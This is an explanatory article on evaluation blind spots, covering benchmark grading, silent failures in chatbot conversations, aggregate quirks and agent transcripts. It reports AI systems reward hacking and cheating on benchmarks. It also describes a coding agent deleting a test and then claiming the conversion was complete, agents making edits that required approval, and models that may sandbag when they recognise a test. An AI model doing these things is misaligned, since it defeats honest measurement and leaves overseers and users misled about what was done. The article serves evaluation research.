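# Blind spots in capability and safety evaluations: why some visible model failures go unrecorded

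## What does it mean for a visible failure to go unrecorded?

AI developers and independent testers evaluate models before and after release to find out what the models can do and whether they behave safely. A model can pass such a test even when the record of its work shows an obvious fault. In one test, GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, played an airline's customer-service agent. In several conversations the customer confirmed a transfer or a cancellation, but GPT-5 never issued the command to carry it out. Each of those conversations still received the full score of 1.0. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes them among 32 full-score conversations that a second language model had flagged for breaches of procedure. On inspection, 30 of the 32 flags were correct; in the other two, the second model had wrongly attributed quirks of the simulation to GPT-5.

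Anyone who opened the record could have seen that the command was missing, but the score did not reflect this, and neither would any report that relied on the score alone. An *unrecorded failure* is one like this, which is visible in a model's output or in the record of its actions but absent from every score, report and decision.

### How an evaluation works

An evaluation is a planned test of a model, with set tasks or questions and a rule for judging the results. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, and safety evaluations test whether it does harm, helps someone else do harm, or breaks its rules.

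Evaluators first choose a set of tasks, often a *benchmark*, which is a fixed set with a scoring rule that lets them compare models. No set of tasks includes every situation that will arise when a model is used. *Coverage* is the share of relevant situations, or relevant kinds of failure, that the tasks test.

Next the evaluators run the model. With a chatbot, this can mean sending a question and saving the answer. An *agent*, a model that works through many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, also needs a *scaffold*, the software that supplies its tools, prompts and feedback. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a loop. The agent starts with its task, its tools and any standing instructions. At each step the model writes some text, often including its reasoning, and usually calls a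 tool. The tool's output or error message feeds into the next step, until the agent stops or hits a limit on steps, time or cost. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example in which evaluators gave agents 40 security puzzles from the benchmark Cybench, in an isolated Linux environment with a command line and a Python interpreter. They told the agents that these were cybersecurity tasks, but not explicitly that this was an evaluation. The full record of such a run is its *transcript*, which engineers also call a log or a trace.

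A grader then scores the answer. It may compare the answer with a stored one or run software tests on submitted code. It may also be a *judge*, a language model that grades another model's work, usually against written criteria called a *rubric*. What the grader receives matters as much as how well it judges. For example, *Willful Disobedience* (2026) explains that the score in the customer-service benchmark τ² depends on the final state of the database and the agent's final communication. Required steps along the way, such as asking the customer to confirm, do not affect the score.

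Finally, the evaluators average the grades and report the result. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, most often reports an average pass rate, the fraction of attempts that succeed (*Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*). A stricter measure, pass^5, estimates the share of tasks that an agent would solve five times out of five. If an agent has succeeded in c of n runs at a task, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to pick five runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to pick five from all n. The evaluators then average these estimates over all tasks. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every attempt would have a pass rate of 80% and a pass^5 of about 33%, from the same transcripts. Neither figure shows what the agent did. Developers publish such numbers in a *system card*, the report that accompanies a model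 and describes its tests and known problems, and people rely partly on these numbers when deciding whether to release or buy the model.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking, as members of a scientific journal club do, what an experiment measured and which claims that measurement supports. A correct final database supports a claim about final databases, but showing that the agent treats customers properly also requires evidence from the conversation.

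### Failure by which standard?

Whether a run contains a failure at all depends on the standard, and the usual standards conflict fairly often.

The narrowest criterion is whether the agent reached the result that the benchmark's designers specified, but designers can make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, an earlier benchmark related to τ² from the company Sierra, and found errors or ambiguities in 25. In nine of them, the expected actions contradicted the agent's policy, so an agent could lose marks for following the policy. After they removed the flawed tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so a good part of the recorded failure was due to the benchmark.

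Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, which can conflict with the task. The AI Security Institute gave agents 71 offensive hacking puzzles, and one agent refused in 10% of its attempts. Each refusal counts as a failure in the pass rate, even though refusing to help with an attack may be correct under the developer's rules.

A model can also fail by not doing what the user wanted. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, gives an example from a study of 8,600 real coding sessions. An agent that was updating a set of software tests deleted one it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. The code compiled and passed its automatic style checks, but a user who wanted all the tests kept got less than the agent had reported.

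Some rule violations would not bother any user. *Willful Disobedience* counts 449 instances in which an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, against its instructions. In 11 more, the agent did arithmetic in its text when the rules required a calculator tool. One of those sums, $248 + $259 = $507, was correct. A customer would hardly object, though a company that must be able to audit every calculation might. Kirgis and colleagues want deployers, the organisations that put agents to work, to decide which runs count as failures, because deployers know their own customers and regulators best. That seems sensible, but it means two people can read the same transcripts correctly and still count different numbers of unrecorded failures.

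### From occurrence to record

When a model is prone to some failure and everyone agrees on the standard, five things still have to happen before the failure affects anyone's decision.

Before a failure can be recorded, a test has to provoke it, and a fixed set of tests mostly provokes the failures its designers had in mind. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) places the company's fixed evaluations under known risks. It also lists monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, which is close to *red teaming* (deliberate attempts by people or models to make a system fail).

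A visible failure can be recorded only if a person or program looks at the part of the output that contains it. The volume of output alone makes this hard. In the AI Security Institute's hacking study, nine models produced 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel. If the grader checks only the end state, the middle of a run may go unread.

To record a failure, the reader has to recognise it as one. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes almost missing one when running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark for *reward hacking*, which means using a shortcut that satisfies the scoring rule but defeats the purpose of the task. The automatic grader marked some runs as cheating. After skimming these runs and finding the model's explanations convincing, peralice at first blamed bugs in the grader. A closer look showed that the grader was right,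 because the numbers in the explanations differed from those in the model's code by enough to change what the solution was doing.

Somebody must also record the failure in enough detail to show what happened. A coding agent may fail because of a small syntax error, or because it deleted an entire branch of a project's code. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a measure of task success alone does not distinguish the two. A spreadsheet with only a pass/fail column would not show the deletion, even if the person filling it in had watched it happen.

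Finally, the note must reach a report or a decision. Findings from transcripts are scattered across blog posts, papers and social media threads, so they are easy to miss. For example, Kirgis and colleagues discovered that another team had already found many of the same flaws in τ-Bench Airline only after finishing their own analysis. They propose a public register of known problems for each benchmark.

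Losses at these steps compound. This table illustrates the effect by applying a share at each step to 1,000 failures already visible in transcripts. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Share that survives (invented) | Failures left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone or something looks at the right part | 0.5 | 500 |
| The reader recognises a failure | 0.8 | 400 |
| Someone writes it down | 0.6 | 240 |
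| The note reaches a report or decision | 0.7 | 168 |

If four successive steps retain 50%, 80%, 60%, and 70% of visible failures, only about 17% are recorded, although no single step loses more than half. If the tests provoked only half of the model's failures, about 8% of all its failures would be recorded. Even if each step retained 90%, about a third of the visible failures would go unrecorded.

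By the same arithmetic, checking more of the transcript would help more than improving the judge. *Sensitivity*, the share of real failures that a grader or detection method catches, is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, for looking and recognising combined. Perfect recognition would raise the final count from 168 to 210, but the judge would still miss failures in the parts of the transcript it never receives. Looking everywhere, with recognition unchanged, would double the count from 168 to 336.

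This model is crude in at least two ways. Each share in the table applies only to the failures that survived the row above. Multiplying averages measured separately for each step would be misleading, because blatant failures tend to survive every step while subtle ones drop out at each. Suppose that half of all failures are blatant and survive each step with probability 0.9, and that the other half are subtle and survive with probability 0.3. The average at each step is 0.6, which gives 13% over four steps, but the true share on record is 33%. The record is therefore fuller than the product suggests but much less representative, since about 99% of the recorded failures are blatant.

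A common failure has many chances to be recorded, but those chances are usually not independent. If each occurrence had an independent 17% chance of being recorded, ten occurrences would give an 84% chance of at least one entry. By contrast, a grader that compares only final databases will miss a fault in the conversation on every run. Blind spots come from systematic misses like this, which repeating the same test does not fix.

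### Failures that closer reading cannot find

A visible failure goes unrecorded when a patient expert with unlimited time could find it in the existing transcripts, but it appears in no score, report or decision. People often confuse such failures with two problems that the expert could not solve: models that behave differently because they recognise a test, and failures that no test has yet provoked. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), from OpenAI, also treats test recognition as a separate problem from poor coverage and unrepresentative tests.

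O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how a model that recognises a test may underperform on a capability evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging, or appear safer than it is. In the latest evidence from OpenAI, however, all six models did worse as agents in safety evaluations than in comparable decisions in real use (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing changed the success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving it in opposite directions. In a quick experiment that peralice presents as tentative, one added line cut Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts in one test from 34% to 7%. That line announced a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour", which revealed the objective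 as well as the test, so the two results may conflict less than they appear to.

Reading transcripts more carefully does not solve this, because a transcript of good behaviour contains no fault to find. A reader can at most notice the model remarking that it seems to be in a test, and such remarks are an unreliable sign. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that the share of alignment test runs with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during part of the training of OpenAI's o3. In one test, which tempted the model to falsify logs, reasoning about oversight and rewards then fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs between that stage and the released model, while misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons or to leave its reasoning about the test unsaid, and OpenAI was still working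 on ways to distinguish the two. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, raises the same doubt about the 80% of runs in which a model makes no remark about being tested.

Researchers therefore need evidence from outside the text, which they can get by comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, or by examining the model's internal workings. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that recognition of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little indication of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour.

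Failures that tests cannot yet provoke are even harder to study, since no test transcript of them exists. Statistical methods can put an upper bound on how common they are without revealing what they look like. Finding them requires new situations, and real use supplies many. After incidents during internal use of a long-running model, OpenAI paused the deployment and built new adversarial evaluations from the failures staff had observed. The company found that improvement on those evaluations correlated with safer behaviour in production.

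## Which failures in ordinary conversations go unnoticed?

OpenAI's staff could turn their bad experiences with the long-running model into new tests because they noticed the problems and had someone to tell. Most chatbot users read the answer, perhaps use it, and close the window without reporting any problem, so the company's transcript of a failed conversation looks much like that of a successful one. Other faults would escape even a user who reported every problem they saw, because each answer is fine by itself and the fault appears only when somebody compares thousands of them.

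### Failures that draw no reaction

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, examined 100,000 English conversations from WildChat to find out how often users did not point out a fault. WildChat is a public collection whose contributors got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations without names. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when the service ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

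Models annotated the transcripts in two stages. First, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each read every transcript and marked which of several dozen signals it contained, such as "user corrects AI", "false confidence" or "silent assumption". Opus 4.6 then used those signals to decide whether the conversation contained a failure, what type of failure it was, and whether the user had reacted, for example by correcting the model, complaining or repeating the request. Potts and Sudhof call a failure without any reaction "invisible", but "silent" is clearer here because a careful reader could still see the failure in the transcript.

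Opus labelled 62,557 of the conversations as failures. In 79% of these the user gave no sign of a problem, in 12% the user reacted, and in 9% the user caught some faults and missed others. A company that relied on complaints would have learned of at most about a fifth of the failed conversations.

Three types of silent failure are much more common than the rest. The first is the *walkaway*, in which the conversation stops with the user's problem unsolved. Someone might ask for a spreadsheet formula, get one that doesn't do what they need, and never write again. The second is the *silent mismatch*, in which the model competently answers a slightly different question from the one the user had. Something like this happened to a teacher who wanted 75 words of directions for running the first meeting of a school's professional learning community. The model gave generic advice about welcoming people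 and doing an icebreaker, went over the word limit, and never asked which grade or subject the group taught.

The third common type is the *confidence trap*, in which the model states something false without hedging and the user accepts it. One user asked which US city had the most gun murders in 2019, and the model named Baltimore. When the user asked for numbers, it reported 348 homicides in Baltimore and 492 in Chicago, and said most in each city were by firearm. It later named Chicago as the city with the most homicides, without mentioning its first answer. Potts and Sudhof also classify this conversation as a *contradiction unravel*, their term for an unacknowledged reversal.

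The other types are rarer. A conversation can *drift* from the user's goal, as when a request for a packing list turns into an essay about the destination. In a *death spiral*, the model returns nearly the same draft after every correction. In a *partial recovery*, it fixes one fault but leaves another. A failure that fits none of these types is a *mystery failure*.

The visibility of failures also varies by subject. Visible failures are most over-represented in software development, where the user can often run the code and see that it is broken. Silent mismatches are more typical of creative writing, which the user can't test by running it.

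### How solid is the 79%?

Much of the 79% comes from people who send one message and leave. They cannot react to the answer in the transcript, so almost any failure in a one-message conversation is silent by definition. In conversations with more than one user message, the silent share falls to 50%. If every failure in a one-message conversation is silent, these two figures imply that such conversations contain about 58% of all failures (0.58 × 100% + 0.42 × 50% = 79%). The 50% figure is probably the better estimate of how often people who continue a conversation let a failure pass without objecting.

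The number of failures found depends greatly on the procedure. For an earlier version of the paper, a single model tagged WildChat conversations under a scheme designed to miss doubtful signals rather than record false ones, and 18% of 168,563 conversations counted as failures. In the current version, 63% do. The silent share of failures was nearly the same in both versions (78% and 79%), which makes it more credible, but neither failure rate is a good measure of how often GPT-4 actually failed its users.

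Some of those failures may also be repeats of a single failure. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), a follow-up study, reports that a template for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney went viral in 2023 and seems mostly not to have worked with the models of the time. The template accounts for 4,335 of the 26,958 conversations in the follow-up's sample. All 4,335 date from before October 2024, and they make up about a quarter of the sampled conversations from that period. The follow-up excludes them from its main analysis. The original study covers much of the same period and shares some of the same transcripts, so the template probably affects its figures.

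The walkaway, in which the user stops replying, is the most common type and the hardest to defend. Its definition treats the missing reply as the sign of failure, but satisfied users stop writing too. Suppose that 30% of answers fail, that 79% of failures draw no reaction, and that 95% of good answers draw none either (the 30% and 95% are invented). Then 26% of the answers followed by silence are failures, slightly below the 30% failure rate for all answers. Silence would then be weak evidence that the answer was fine. An annotator therefore has to judge the last answer itself before calling an abrupt ending a failure.

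Annotators could barely agree on that judgement. Potts and Sudhof measure agreement with κ, which corrects for chance agreement: κ = (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the share of cases on which annotators agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For the walkaway, κ was 0.81 when annotators worked from the list of signals and 0.16 when they read the transcripts themselves. One of the signals is "user abandons thread", so annotators working from the list needed little judgement to choose "walkaway".

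The other results show the same gap. For sorting conversations into silent, visible, mixed or no failure, κ was 0.84 from the signals and 0.62 from the transcripts. The high agreement from the signals shows that the second stage is repeatable, but not that the signals are right. Agreement on several signals was poor, with κ at 0.46 for "false confidence" and 0.20 for "silent assumption". For the earlier version, each author also read 100 transcripts and judged the annotations to be good, but they read the transcripts alongside the model's analysis, which makes it easy to agree.

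Only 10 failures ended up in the mystery category, but this does not show that the taxonomy covers nearly everything. The annotator had instructions to use the category sparingly and to prefer a specific type "if one fits even partially". It also saw only the signals, so it could not recognise a kind of failure that had no signal on the list. In the earlier version, a simple rule assigned "mystery" to any failure with no other tag, and it was then the third most common silent type. It was much more common still when GPT-5.2 did the tagging.

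The agreement figures for this category are also odd. Raw agreement is 93%, with a κ of 0.84 from the signals. By the formula above, chance agreement must then have been about 56%, which happens when roughly a third of the conversations carry the label. A share that large is hard to reconcile with 10 cases in 62,557. The figures nearly match those for conversations with no failure, so the row may have the wrong name.

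Both authors work at Bigspin AI, a company that looks for hidden failures in AI conversations, according to TWiT's *Can your AI be failing silently?*, a write-up of a technology podcast. The company benefits from a large estimate of silent failure, but the authors have released their data and code, so sceptics can redo the count.

The transcripts are old, and newer models do much better on the same requests. Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 opening messages from one-message conversations to GPT-4.1 and to the three models that had marked the signals. By the same annotation method, 41.7% of the original answers failed, compared with under 10% of the newer models' answers. This is hard to reconcile with an estimate in the earlier version of the paper. After a model had read 1,044 failures, the authors estimated that 94% of those involving the interaction itself would persist with a more capable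 model.

The true improvement may be somewhat smaller, because three of the four tested models also did the annotation. Potts and Sudhof add that most of the remaining failures are still silent, but no user saw the new answers, so nobody could have reacted to them. The kinds of problems that remained are more informative. Sonnet 4.6 went ahead without asking a needed question in 21.7% of cases, down from 39.5% for the original answers, while the share of answers that delivered more than the user wanted rose from 17.2% to 27.9%. Annotators agreed poorly on both signals, so these figures are rough.

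### Who complains, and about what

Only some failures draw complaints, and these come disproportionately from conversations with skilled users. *A paradox of AI fluency* used a model to rate how skilfully each user worked with a chatbot. The chatbot failed in 64% of conversations with the most fluent users and 24% of those with the least fluent, apparently mainly because fluent users bring harder tasks. These failures were visible 59% of the time for the most fluent users and 12% of the time for the least fluent, so a visible failure occurs in about 38% of the first group's conversations and 3% of the second's. A developer who counted complaints would think the chatbot failed the most fluent users 13 times as often as the least fluent, when the actual ratio is below three.

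This result is partly circular, because users are rated as more fluent when they refine their requests and question the output, and those same behaviours make failures visible. So it doesn't show that teaching people to use chatbots would make them notice more failures. The sampling problem remains either way, since conversations with people who accept answers passively contain little evidence of what went wrong.

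Rating buttons do not reliably record failures in ordinary conversations. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an internal chat assistant over nine weeks, in about 6,300 conversations and 36,000 turns. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down far less often than they expressed detectable sentiment in their messages. Strong sentiment was also rare. About 0.2% of turns, or some 70, were extremely negative, and 0.03% were extremely positive.

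Interviews in *Feedback by Design* (2026) help explain why some failures go unnoticed. One participant said that "explaining why [a response is wrong] is hard". Another gave up on correcting a system that got basic things wrong more than twice, and a third abandoned a task if it wasn't working within 15 to 20 minutes. Some users therefore leave because the system failed them, and these failures are among the worst, but the transcripts can look just like those of users who got what they needed.

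Users give more feedback than the feedback buttons record, but much of it is indirect, such as rephrasing a request. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) densely labelled 34 WildChat conversations and found roughly 200 instances of feedback. The paper's full title describes such feedback as "noisy as a learning signal".

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the graders are largely at fault. They took good answers to 500 difficult prompts and had a model plant one error in each, in four different ways. The model might swap cause and effect, or drop the condition from a database command so that the command deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. A second model then tried to improve the faulty answer, with or without a simulated user's feedback. A small model repaired 77.9% of the errors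 with feedback and 42.7% without. A larger model repaired 95.6% with feedback and 86.3% without.

They then asked a strong judge to compare the two versions in cases where only the one written with feedback had fixed the problem. With planted errors, the judge preferred the large model's corrected answer in 54.6% of cases. With feedback from real conversations, it preferred the corrected answer in only 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. The real-conversation figures are less reliable, because another model decided which answers were fixed, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check (κ of 0.24, against 0.81 for the planted errors). Even so, the planted errors show that a judge can prefer an answer with a known fault to one without it. The model annotators behind the WildChat count will also have missed failures that only the user could see, such as an answer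 that didn't fit a situation the user never described.

Complaints still need sorting before anyone can use them. In the same study, a model judged that 47.9% of the real feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The rest reflected personal wishes, like that of a user who asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan. Conversely, users enjoy some faults, and the best-known case is the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in 2025. User reactions can still be useful. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), from OpenAI, describes using reasoning models to find unexpected misbehaviour from how users respond, though this method can only start from users who do respond.

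### Faults that no single answer contains

Some problems would go unrecorded even if every user reported every fault. Evaluations usually grade one answer at a time, but in these cases the fault is how often something happens across many answers.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one example. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company began to check its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers asked for those words to be included in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. No drop in an evaluation score had pointed to the change. A single "little goblin" in a metaphor is harmless, perhaps even charming, and a grader who sees one answer has no reason to mark it down. The users had complained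 only about tone, and their complaints led to the discovery only because the researcher had already noticed the words.

Ordinary reading would not have been enough to detect the change. Suppose the word "goblin" appeared in 1 of every 1,000 answers before the launch (an invented figure) and in 2.75 of every 1,000 afterward, a 175% rise. Someone who read 100 answers from each version would most likely not see the word in either set. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)² answers from each version, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Here that is roughly 9,600.

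Checking every word in a vocabulary of 50,000, with a threshold made stricter to account for the number of words, would take about 40,000 answers from each version, which is very little for a company with ChatGPT's traffic. Interpreting the results is harder, because any two versions of a model will differ in a great many words, nearly all for uninteresting reasons, and a person has to decide which differences matter.

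OpenAI did not find the first numbers especially alarming. Mentions of the creatures became more frequent with GPT-5.4, and this time the company looked for the source. At the time, ChatGPT offered a selectable "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

The cause was reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces answers and a reward signal scores them. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the nerdy style favoured the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. This explains why the Nerdy personality used them, but as training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy setting, so the habit appears to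 have transferred. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then strengthened it, because developers reused some of the model's own answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, as examples for further training. A search of such examples for GPT-5.5 found many with the two words. Further searching turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

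OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI resorted to a standing instruction against using the words in Codex, its coding tool.

Mentions of goblins do little harm. But a model that recommended one medicine a little too often, or was slightly less encouraging to applicants with certain names, would produce the same kind of evidence, because each answer would be defensible and only the totals would be wrong. Those faults would also be harder to notice, since no odd word would recur in the answers.

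### When models give the same answer

The totals can also be wrong across companies. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as asking for a motto or a metaphor about time, and had each model answer every request 50 times. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then measured the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

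When one model answered the same request several times, the average similarity among its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote the identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Jiang and colleagues gave as a reference point that answers to unrelated requests have a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2, which makes a score of 0.8 look extreme. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70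 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In one of the tests by Jiang and colleagues, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8, which is two to three times as many. The excess is real but much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

The objection is weaker for content. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label what each metaphor compared time to, and a river appeared in 90.2% of the answers they obtained from the original experiment. They don't dispute this concentration, but they argue that "time is a river" is among the oldest human metaphors, so the models may be reproducing human answers faithfully, and that nobody had collected human answers to compare. They tried to collect some in a small pilot, but dropped it because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

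*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, October 2026) compared answers from 23 models with answers that volunteers had already written to the same 390 prompts in 13 languages. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from two different people. The models' answers were more alike than the people's in every language except Basque.

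This is better evidence, though each prompt had only about three human answers, and the models' answers were four times as long as the human ones. Davey and colleagues checked that length does not explain why one model repeats itself, but they don't report checking this for the comparison between models.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, eight times each, and counted exact matches, which avoids using embeddings or length. When asked to name a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. Even when asked for any word at all, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. Their answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories, based on existing data from people asked to name members of a category. The one-word format doesn't seem to be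 responsible, because "oak" led just as often when models could answer at any length.

A grader who marked these answers one by one would give full marks to every "oak", because each is a valid answer. Whether the sameness counts as a failure depends on the use. It hardly matters to someone who wants one example of a tree, but it matters more to a class of students who all ask for essay ideas, or to a company that consults several models hoping for independent opinions. To detect the sameness, evaluators have to score a set of answers together and compare the set with a reference, preferably a human one.

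Grading answers one at a time may add to the problem when the grades are used in training. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with scores from automated judges and from reward models, the graders that developers use in training. The automatic scores matched human ratings less well among answers that people rated about equally. If a reward model ranks one of several equally good answers first, training rewards the model for giving that answer every time. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Parikh followed three openly published models through their stages of training and found that the largest shift towards the common answers came earlier, when the models learned to imitate example responses.

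## What does a pass or fail score leave out of an agent's run?

An agent may take hundreds of steps in a single run, but most benchmarks record only whether it passed or failed.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Their 21,730 runs produced 2.5 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or about 115,000 per run. Each run usually adds only a 1 or a 0 to the average score. To learn what had happened during the runs, the team also had a judge read 2,184 transcripts, about a tenth of the total, from four of the benchmarks.

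Kirgis and colleagues group what a pass or fail score leaves out under three questions: whether the score reflects what the agent can do, whether that ability would carry over to real use, and whether the agent reached the result in a way that a deployer could accept. The first two come from measurement theory, where they are known as internal and external validity. The third concerns safety, and answering yes to the first two does not settle it.

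### Answers that agents looked up or faked

In AssistantBench, one of the leaderboard's benchmarks, agents answer questions by searching the web. In eight cases an agent came across the benchmark's answer, either in a paper or on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data. Not all of the agents used it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried on without the answer in one run, and GPT-4.1 decided not to use it in another. A correct final answer would earn the same score whether the agent had copied it or worked it out.

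In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the results of a search for such cases in CAISI's old transcripts. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. A model can cheat without breaking a stated rule. CAISI's *Background* to the findings explains that the definition depends on the evaluator's intent because the question is whether the score still measures the intended skill.

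In some cases, the agent looks up the answer. On the security benchmark Cybench, an agent proves it has solved a puzzle by submitting a secret string. GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough, searched it for text in the right format and submitted the match. Other cases are reward hacking. CAISI describes a task from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source software, in which a built-in check failed because some keys and values overlapped. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates. OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the check instead, and the tests passed. On another benchmark, CVE-Bench, agents have to exploit a specified vulnerability to affect a server, for example by making it unresponsive. GPT-4o instead sent the server random data until it stopped responding.

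These successes were mostly rare. They made up at least 0.3% of the transcripts on Cybench and at least 4.8% on CVE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, at least 0.1% of runs succeeded by looking up newer code and at least 0.2% by disabling checks. These figures are lower bounds because people confirmed every success counted, but the search may have missed others.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. Every model that CAISI tested on Cybench tried at least once to guess the secret string, and some did so in most of their runs. Guessing never worked, so these runs scored 0, the same as an honest failure. An evaluator who kept only the scores would therefore lose most of the evidence about whether a model is inclined to cheat.

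How often a model cheats is also a poor guide to how much cheating raises its score. According to the blog moogician, IQuest-Coder-V1 had a reported SWE-bench score of 81.4%, but researchers found that in 24.4% of its runs it had looked up the fix in the project's history of changes. The corrected score was 76.2%, about five points lower, so many of those runs would apparently have had the same result without the lookup. The effect is larger in other settings. According to CAISI, the evaluation company Scale AI found that blocking access to Hugging Face reduced models' performance by about 15% on the benchmarks it studied.

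### Harm on the way to a result

An agent can also reach the correct result while taking actions that an employer would not allow, and a pass score doesn't record them. An analysis cited by Kirgis and colleagues found policy violations in nearly 40% of the tasks that web agents completed successfully.

In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) looked for such actions without relying on a judge. Nine models attempted each of 20 customer service and IT support tasks several times, and a program compared the whole database before and after every run. One task involved a system change that needed approval from a review board, so the agent was supposed to stop and wait. Three of the models made unauthorised edits, in a total of 20 runs, and the benchmark's own check passed 18 of those runs. That check tested only whether the agent had reopened a certain incident and whether the change still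 had its original status.

Khurdi calls all these edits "damage", which may be too strong a word for some of them. In the 18 runs that passed, the agent left the status alone and changed a description, a plan, or some notes. Khurdi's released results contain 58 damaging runs of this task. The benchmark's check failed all 37 in which the agent changed the status and passed all 21 in which it changed only other things. The check therefore caught the more serious violation, but recorded it the same way as a failure to do the work.

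A pass or fail score leaves out how serious a failure was. On the web benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues studied, an agent scores 0 whether it declines to answer or leaks a user's credit card details. In their τ-Bench Airline transcripts, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. Another, built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, refunded $200 when its instructions allowed $100.

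Both examples come from a scaffold that the team later excluded from its results because the sample conversations it gave to agents included real test tasks. The judge found this leak only after the team had spent about $1,000 on the runs. The leak makes those agents' scores meaningless, but the wrong charges still happened, even though the agents had some of the test material.

Sometimes the only sign of trouble is in the model's written reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's o3 considered underperforming on a test of its abilities and then answered honestly. A grader that sees only the answer can't tell this run from one in which the model never considered underperforming.

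### Work that passes its tests but is not good enough

Software benchmarks usually grade code by running tests on it. Code can pass these tests and still break something else in the project, or be so badly written that nobody would want to maintain it. The most direct measurement of this problem is *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the independent evaluation group METR. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.

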